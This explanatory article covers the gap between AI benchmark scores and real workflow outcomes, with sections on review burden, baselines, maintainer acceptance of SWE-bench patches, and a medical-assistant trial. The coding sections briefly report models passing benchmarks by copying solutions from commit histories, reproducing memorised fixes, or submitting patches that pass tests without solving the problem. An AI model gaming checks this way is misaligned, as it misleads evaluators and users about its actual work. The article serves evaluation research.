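# Why offline benchmark scores can mislead about AI workflow outcomes: review burden, automation bias and shadow-mode trials

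## What do an offline benchmark and a workflow trial each measure?

An offline benchmark is a fixed set of stored tasks on which evaluators run an AI system and grade its output, producing a score such as 86 percent correct. A workflow trial tests the system in the work people want it for and measures the workflow outcome, which is what the whole process delivers once staff, tools and rules are part of it. Examples of workflow outcomes are the time taken to finish a job and the number of errors left in the finished work.

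Evaluators usually get benchmark scores first because benchmarks are easy to repeat. They can rerun one on every new version of a system, over thousands of tasks, without involving customers or patients. A workflow trial needs staff, live cases and often weeks or months. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that is most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

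### The parts of a benchmark

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides usable definitions. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion of success. Each run at a task is an attempt (Anthropic calls it a "trial", which could be confused with a medical trial). A grader marks the attempt, and can be code that runs software tests, a second language model that follows a written marking scheme, or a human expert. The score combines the marks.

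Language models answer differently from run to run, so evaluators often run each task several times, and the benchmark score can depend heavily on how they combine the results. If a system succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The first figure is relevant to someone who can pick the best of three drafts, and the second to a company whose customers expect the same service every time.

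The choice of grader also affects what a benchmark measures. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic grading tends to make evaluators measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. It recommends checking automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

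Anthropic gives the example of an agent (a system that acts through software tools over many steps) asked to book a flight. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, so a good grader checks the database instead of relying on the agent's message. Even then, the database is part of the test, and no one pays for or takes the flight.

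### From score to outcome in four links

Suppose the same agent works on a company's travel desk. Employees send in requests, some without a return date, and the agent proposes an itinerary for each. A clerk checks the itinerary against company policy and the traveller's diary, then approves, edits or rejects it. Someone pays for the trip, and the traveller either reaches the meeting or doesn't. Almost all workflows have the same parts: incoming cases, AI output, a human check, an action and a consequence. NIST (2025) calls the two settings model testing, which evaluates a system with a pre-defined set of prompts, and field testing, which examines what happens when people use it in realistic conditions.

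For a high score to mean a good outcome, four things have to hold:

1. Task match: the test tasks resemble the real ones.
2. Output quality: the output is good enough to use.
3. Review: the person who checks the output keeps what is right and corrects what is wrong.
4. Consequence: the resulting action brings about what people wanted.

Psychological testing has long been concerned with whether a test's tasks match the real ones, and the terms for this come from that field. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper on construct validity in language-model benchmarks, uses "content validity" for whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being tested, and "ecological validity" for the test's relevance to real settings. A benchmark of complete, well-worded travel requests has little of either for a travel desk where half the requests lack a date. Someone has to collect real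 requests and compare them with the benchmark to find this mismatch, because the score doesn't show it.

A benchmark directly measures only output quality, and it does so by the grader's standard. An itinerary with valid flights at a legal fare may pass the benchmark, but the clerk may still reject it because it leaves 35 minutes to change planes in a large airport.

Review can undo a good score or rescue a poor one, and a little arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose the agent gets 90 of every 100 bookings right. A clerk who approves everything lets 10 errors through. A careful clerk who corrects eight of the ten, and leaves the good bookings alone, lets two through. A clerk who distrusts the agent might correct five of the ten and spoil nine of the 90 good ones, which makes 14 errors. In general, let p be the share of outputs that are right, d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer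 corrects, and r the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then

error rate after review = (1 − p)(1 − d) + p·r

The benchmark supplies an estimate of p. It holds no information about d or r, or about how many minutes each clerk spent.

What reviewers do also depends on how the organisation uses the output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical prediction models, notes that the same probability can serve as an automatic rule, a second reader, a score for sorting the queue, or a prompt for further testing. Each use leads to a different action and so has different consequences.

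A correct booking is worth nothing if the client has cancelled the meeting. More often, people measure a stand-in for the outcome. For example, clerks may like the agent's itineraries, and their approval is easy to record, but it doesn't show whether travellers arrive on time.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, distinguish two kinds of assumption by the data needed to test them. A "task assumption" concerns the conversations themselves, including who writes the questions and whether the exchange takes one turn or several. One can test it by sampling prompts and responses from the benchmark and from real use, then checking the hypothesis that their distributions, P_B and P_D, are equal. An "outcome assumption" concerns matters outside the conversation, such as whether the user or the system makes the final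 decision, and whether the measured result tracks the one that counts. Refining the stored tasks cannot test these assumptions. Of the four links, better benchmark design can repair task match and bring the grader's standard closer to the user's, but studying review and consequence requires observing people.

Raman and colleagues admit that the division is a matter of degree. They also treat software as an exception, arguing that evaluators can reproduce coding work in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. That seems right for testing whether a program runs. It is less convincing for judging whether a proposed change to a software project is useful, since a human reviewer still has to accept the change, and it then has to keep working alongside everything else in the project.

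The same authors write the gap between benchmark performance R_B and performance in real use R_D as a sum:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Each Γ_a (gamma) is the part of the gap that comes from one assumption, *a*, failing in practice. They offer this as a rough diagnostic, because the size of each term depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions. The terms can add up to a positive or negative gap.

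Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, explain why benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a system can do. Scores can be too high because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to benchmark, and because test questions leak into training data. They can be too low because an agent that could do the job fails the test when it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software) or a limit on the number of requests, which a colleague could resolve in seconds. Benchmarks also run on small budgets, which limit what a system can attempt. Sometimes the marking scheme is too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

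According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, an accurate system may have no practical use in a clinic, while a moderately accurate one may be valuable if it safely decides which patients get a scarce confirmatory test first.

### Compared with what?

Suppose the travel desk now makes two errors in every hundred bookings. Judging whether that is an improvement requires a baseline, which is the result the same work would give without the AI system or with the existing system.

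Most benchmarks compare AI systems with one another. Some add human scores on the same tasks, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends as a way to tell whether, for instance, 10 percent is a strong result or a weak one. That is helpful, but it sets the machine alone against a person alone. The travel desk faces a different choice, between a clerk with the agent and the clerk as she works today, who already has a search engine and a booking site. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, stress that any comparison group has some technology to hand, so that the measured effect of AI is always relative to it. (Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes.)

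The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same case under the other arrangement. If someone takes a tablet for a headache and the pain fades within an hour, the counterfactual is the course of that headache without the tablet. Nobody can observe it, so every baseline is a substitute for it, and some baselines are better substitutes than others.

A substitute is bad when there is confounding, which means that another factor influences both who gets the treatment and how things turn out. For example, children with larger shoes read better because older children have larger feet and more schooling. At work, the keenest staff are often the first to pick up a new tool, and they may have been faster than their colleagues before they used it.

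Random assignment is the standard remedy for biased comparisons. A gardener testing a new plant food will be tempted to use it on the pots by the sunny window. If she tosses a coin for each pot instead, the two groups will get equal sunlight on average, and they will also be balanced on average in everything she never thought to measure. With few pots, the groups can still differ by chance.

A result needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance alone could have moved it. Suppose a café asks 500 randomly chosen customers whether they like the new coffee, and 430 do. The estimate is 86 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 89. If the café repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true figure. With 5,000 customers, the interval would shrink to about 85 to 87. But if the café asked only people who come in at seven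 in the morning, a larger sample would give a more precise estimate for those customers without showing whether afternoon customers like the coffee.

The same goes for a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, an example from the textbook chapter *Validity* by Stanford AIMS Lab. Testing the model on more questions of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of its performance on that kind of question. No interval around the score can show whether the model would do as well on differently worded questions or in real use.

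### Five kinds of evidence

Several designs fall between the stored task and the full trial. In a simulated study, people work on prepared cases with the system. In shadow mode, called a silent trial in medicine, the system runs on live cases but its output is hidden from the people doing the work. A controlled trial assigns tasks, people or groups to work with or without the system, at random where possible. A cohort comparison measures users against similar non-users, or against their own earlier results, without random assignment.

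| Kind of evidence | Live cases? | Do the people doing the work see the output? | Does it affect the work? | Fair baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | No | No | No | Rarely; mostly other AI systems |
| Simulated study with people | No | Yes | No | Yes, if a comparable group handles the same cases without AI |
| Shadow mode | Yes | No | No | In part; ordinary decisions on the same cases |
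| Controlled trial | Usually | Yes, in the AI group | Yes, on live cases | Yes, most securely with random assignment |
| Cohort comparison | Yes | Yes, among users | Yes | Only as far as the groups are alike |

The designs partly overlap. Researchers can randomly assign people within a simulation, which makes it a controlled trial in method, but one without real consequences.

A simulation covers the review link as well as what an offline test covers. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, a paper on medical consultations, proposes simulation for studying how people verify output and respond to unexpected questions. Shadow mode is strong on the task match link. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends it because the cases arrive in their true mix, with variation that old records may lack. A trial can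 cover the consequence link only if the output changes the work and somebody measures the effects, beyond counting clerks' approvals.

The baseline column needs care even where the answer is yes. *A Relational Framework* recommends comparing an AI-assisted consultation with both usual care and a well-designed aid that contains no AI, since laying out the options clearly may help patients with or without AI. The travel desk has the same problem if it introduces the agent together with a tidier request form, because any improvement in bookings may come from the form.

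The rows are also not ranked by quality of evidence. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* arranges medical validation in seven levels, from reuse of the original data up to monitored deployment, and treats the levels as a measure of breadth. A study on live patients can still be biased if it is badly designed, and a rigorous test on another hospital's old records can provide good evidence of whether a model works outside the place where it was built.

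## Why can output that passes a benchmark fail in use?

The people who design a grader often want different things from the output than the people who use it. Software is a good place to measure this difference because the developers who maintain open-source projects already have a routine for deciding which changes to accept.

Since 2024, AI developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source projects, to measure coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. An agent receives the problem report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The grader runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed.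 Tests in the second group pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

In the projects themselves, a patch arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before merging it into the main code. The grader checks only whether the tests pass. The maintainer has to work with the code afterwards, so she also checks whether other people can read it and whether it follows the project's conventions.

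### What maintainers did with code that had passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards directly ("PRs" are pull requests). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The study covered 95 of the 500 issues and used patches from five models, the oldest a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as in an ordinary review, and METR didn't tell them where each patch came from. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any refusal.

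Reviewers are inconsistent, so a refusal doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50 percent, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

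After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues, while maintainers accepted its patches on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

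The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68 percent. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already in their projects, which would have raised the 68 percent and made the adjusted gap too large. Still, METR reports a gap in all three projects, of 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

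Maintainers refused some patches for code quality because they were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. More seriously, some patches broke other code, and some passed every test without properly solving the problem. The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of these serious faults in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

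The evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

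METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. Most SWE-bench issues take people similar amounts of time, so METR had to extrapolate to get these figures. It is more confident that there is a large difference between them than it is in either figure.

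Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. The study therefore measured first drafts. It didn't measure how many drafts become acceptable after a round of comments, or how much of a maintainer's time that takes. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

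The review differed from real life in other ways. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every pull request, although METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches because nobody had told the agents to write any.

### Newer models and stricter graders

METR does not appear to have repeated the study with models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nearest substitute is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Cognition asked more than 20 maintainers to write tasks from their own projects, along with the criteria for merging a solution. Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet to be merged, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of the criteria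 it meets.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June 2026 results, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent on the hardest 50.

A maintainer may object to code that works. In one task, the agent had to write a helper function for warnings and use it for every warning in the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for only the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The printed text is the same as if every line had gone through the helper, so the patch would pass a test that only compares that text. But the maintainer had made this a blocker because, if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

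These scores can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed since Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the tasks are harder by design and the grader applies criteria fixed in advance, some with the help of a language model, instead of asking a maintainer about each patch. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the field. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. The results do support the conclusion that in mid-2026 strong models still often fell short of maintainers' written requirements on difficult work. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned requirements from real code reviews, such as compatibility, into separate tests and ran them alongside the usual functional tests. It similarly found that many repairs passed the functional tests but broke a review requirement.

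METR's study measures how far a grader's verdicts differ from a reviewer's, but even code that a reviewer approves can fail to deliver the intended result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested whether 30 coding-agent fixes for slow software, all merged by maintainers, made it faster. Eighteen met the study's standard for doing what they promised, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. For 17 of the 28 fixes whose tests the researchers could compare, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown an improvement.

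### When a person stands between the model and the task

A maintainer can at least read the whole patch. In a conversation, the user also decides what information the model receives, so information can be lost in either direction between them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults.

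Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions that would fit. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

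The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone, given the full scenario | Model, in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

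The models alone were right about the course of action in 56.3 percent of cases on average, while participants using them were right in less than 44.2 percent. The control group did as well as these participants on the course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

Part of the loss came from participants giving the model incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more symptoms later. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would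 normally ask about that, because patients can't be expected to know which details matter.

The rest of the loss occurred between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

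Some of the drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if one item on its list matched, which favors long lists, and the participants' lists were short. The participants were healthy people reading a script, without the fear or first-hand knowledge of someone in pain. The study ran between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether real users would also get better results.

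Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. The researchers first picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got that scenario right. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their success on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did on it. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

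### Assumptions about data, users and goals

Raman and colleagues used the data from this study to break down the fall from 95 to 34 percent by changing one test condition at a time. Accuracy fell to 83 percent when the model received messages written by participants instead of the doctors' full scenarios, and to 64 percent when whole conversations replaced single messages. The last 30 points were lost between the model's suggestions and the participants' final written answers.

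| Change from the original test | Accuracy afterwards | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None: full scenario written by doctors | 95% | |
| Participants write the message | 83% | 12 |
| Participant and model hold a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

Of the four links between a score and an outcome, task match accounts for the first 31 points lost and review for the last 30, with a patient instead of an expert as the reviewer. A benchmark built from real patients' messages and conversations could therefore capture the first 31 points, but not the last 30. The split of the 31 points into 12 and 19 depends on the order of the changes, and Raman and colleagues don't expect the numbers to hold for other studies.

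Nobody who writes a licensing-style question claims that patients describe their symptoms as completely as a doctor would. The assumption enters when someone reads the score as a prediction about patients. Raman and colleagues give further examples, which concern different parts of the work:

- Data. Hager and colleagues (2024) compared models' results on licensing exams with their results on real hospital records, and performance fell by up to 15 percent. Exam questions supply everything needed at the start, while information about a real patient may be incomplete and change over time.
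- Users. Bean and colleagues' models did well when their answer was final, and the score was informative only for a service in which the model decides.
- Goals. Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied health workers who decide which patients to test for illnesses such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions after reading a model's advice and thought better of the notes they wrote with its help, but they became no better at giving the tests to the patients who needed them. Their good opinion was a poor stand-in for the goal.

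SWE-bench Verified has counterparts to all three. If we read its score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve, we assume that the issue text contains what the agent needs, that nobody has to approve or maintain the patch, and that a patch that passes the tests fixes the problem. METR's 24 points are therefore evidence against the exception that Raman and colleagues make for software.

One proposed remedy is a "BenchmarkCard", a short form in which a benchmark's designers state who wrote the examples, whether the information is complete, whether the exchange takes one turn or several, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what the score measures. Someone considering the system then checks each answer against their own setting. This would take little effort, but nobody has yet shown that it changes decisions.

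### When the score is too low

A grader can also fail work that a user would have been glad to have. Let s be the share of outputs that pass the grader, a the share of those that users accept, and b the share of failing outputs that users would have accepted. The share of all outputs that users would accept is

u = s·a + (1 − s)·b

If s is the share of outputs that pass the benchmark, a is the share of passing outputs that are good, and b is the share of failing outputs that are good, then the score s is too high when the bad work that passes, s(1 − a), exceeds the good work that fails, (1 − s)b. The score is too low when more good work fails than bad work passes, and it is right by luck when the two amounts are equal.

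METR's averages give s ≈ 0.58 and, before adjustment, a ≈ 0.39. METR assumed b was zero, citing a small check in which maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, but setting b to 1/27 would raise u by less than two points.

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 suggests that b can be much larger for strong models. OpenAI selected 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each. It concluded that 59.4 percent had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5 percent the tests were too narrow, meaning that passing them required a particular way of solving the problem. In one example, the task is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints in Python code. The tests import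 a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8 percent the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had requested. For example, one original pull request fixed three separate problems with a mathematical function, and the tests check all three although the benchmark's description mentions only one.

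The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 found hard. That is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every sound problem but couldn't guess hidden requirements might score no higher than about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. Weak models fail mostly because their code is wrong, but faulty problems make up much of what a strong model still fails, so its score no longer shows whether it has improved.

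The same faults also favor models that have seen the answers. SWE-bench problems come from public projects, which many AI developers use as training data, and OpenAI found that every model it probed could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem text. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Because a model that solves the problem another way fails the tests, the benchmark can rank it below a weaker model that remembers the parameter's name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", after an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of its problems contained errors.

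Incomplete work can pass a benchmark when the tests cover too little. OpenAI reported this fault in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An audit led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 27.4 percent of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers classed 34.1 percent that way. Some tests were too strict, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers considered low test coverage the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks, against 4.1 percent in the agents' review.

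If 66 to 73 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed some broken ones. It may have guessed a hidden requirement, benefited from a lax test or found the answer somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes.

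The software a model works through can also make its score too low. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3 percent with only a plain command line and 50.7 percent with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The full GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 and 54.7 percent, and OpenAI reported 57.7 percent for it. Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose significantly when it upgraded its tools and limits in February 2026. METR took its patches from Epoch AI's runs before that upgrade. It guesses that the older tools lowered the test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rate about equally, but it hasn't tested this.

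## How much work does checking AI output add?

Review burden is the time and attention people spend checking, correcting or rejecting AI output. When METR's maintainers refused a patch, they had already spent time reading it, and someone still had to fix the original problem. Benchmark scores don't include review burden, so a system can score well and still take more of its users' time than it saves.

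A simple time account for one piece of work shows when this happens. Let h be the minutes the work takes by hand, s the minutes needed to set up the AI system (writing the request and gathering the material), r the minutes needed to review the output, and u the share of outputs that are usable. If a person redoes the unusable ones by hand, then on average

time with AI = s + r + (1 − u)·h

AI saves time when this is less than h, so the break-even value of u is (s + r)/h.

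Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand, or 5 minutes to set up and 15 to review with AI. The break-even share is then 20/60, or one third.

| Usable share | Set-up and review | Redoing by hand | Total | Compared with 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 min | 24 min | 44 min | saves 16 |
| 33⅓% | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min | even |
| 30% | 20 min | 42 min | 62 min | loses 2 |

Suppose the system passes 60 percent of benchmark tasks, and the team expects to save 16 minutes per report. If reviewers accept only half of the outputs that would pass, roughly as METR found with its maintainers, then 30 percent of outputs are usable and the team loses 2 minutes per report.

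This calculation is based on the assumptions that reviewers recognise every unusable output, that an unusable draft is worthless, and that handmade work needs no checking. If a reviewer can instead repair a bad draft in 20 minutes, the work takes 34 minutes at a usable share of 30 percent, which turns the loss into a saving of 26 minutes. If a colleague would also spend ten minutes checking a handmade report, h rises to 70 and the break-even share falls to 29 percent. But if the output is so long that reviewing it takes 40 minutes, the break-even share rises to 75 percent. If reviewers approve bad output, u looks higher than it is, and the errors appear later in finished work.

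The time saved also depends on whose minutes are counted, because often one person prepares the work and another checks it. At a usable share of 60 percent, the writer spends 5 minutes on set-up and an average of 24 on redoing reports, so she saves 31 of her 60 minutes. Her colleague spends 15 minutes checking, which reduces the net saving to 16 minutes. A company that asked only its writers would therefore overestimate the time saved by about a factor of two.

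### Why volume matters

Reviewers have a limited number of minutes each day. When AI helps people produce more drafts, the drafts wait longer for review, and the wait grows much faster than the number of drafts. In the simplest model of a queue,

mean time in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a reviewer can check ten items a day. If seven arrive each day, each item takes a third of a day on average, including both the wait and the review. If nine arrive, it takes one day, and if 9.8 arrive, it takes five. So a 40 percent rise in arrivals, from 7 to 9.8, makes the delay 15 times as long. The average number of items waiting or under review rises from about two to 49.

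This formula assumes that a single reviewer takes items in order, that items arrive at random moments, and that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution). It applies only if arrivals stay below capacity long enough for the queue to settle, which never happens at ten or more arrivals a day. If every review took the same time, the wait before review would be half as long, but it would still rise sharply near capacity.

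The model also assumes that the reviewer never hurries. Real reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less carefully, and their managers can let some work skip review.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses, using data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in those months.

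Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI, since other things changed at the company too. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as many pull requests at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain. Averaged over all months after adoption, the increase is 42 percent in their simplest model. It is about 14 percent, and not significant at the 5 percent level, in a model that compares adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted.

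Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company responded mainly by shifting review to software, and the remaining human review became less thorough.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
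| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Since the total tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and the extra pull requests went through without it.

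He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review and received about 9 percent more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of review. By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests had the AI label, so the comparison group was small and may have been unusual.

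The company's merge count didn't reflect this shift in reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures of quality are coarse and can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending for the tools, so its output gains are probably larger than most firms would get.

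### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether additional code turns into software that people can use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and combined public activity with Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who used AI privately.

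After adopting successive tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), an increase of 180 percent. The effect shrank at each stage from code to release:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
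| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value near zero means that extra code is almost useless without extra human work. They estimate σ at 0.25. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

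[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage initially depends on the previous one. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

The model fits the pattern, but Demirer and colleagues didn't time any reviews, and review can't explain all of the drop. The steepest fall is between lines of code and files, before anyone opens a pull request, and may partly reflect AI code being longer than necessary. Some teams also release on a fixed schedule, so they would put more changes into each release instead of releasing more often. Still, growth in code is clearly a poor guide to growth in finished software. The researchers also found more new apps on most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no rise in total use of new apps during the apps'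 first three months.

### Are agent-written pull requests harder to review?

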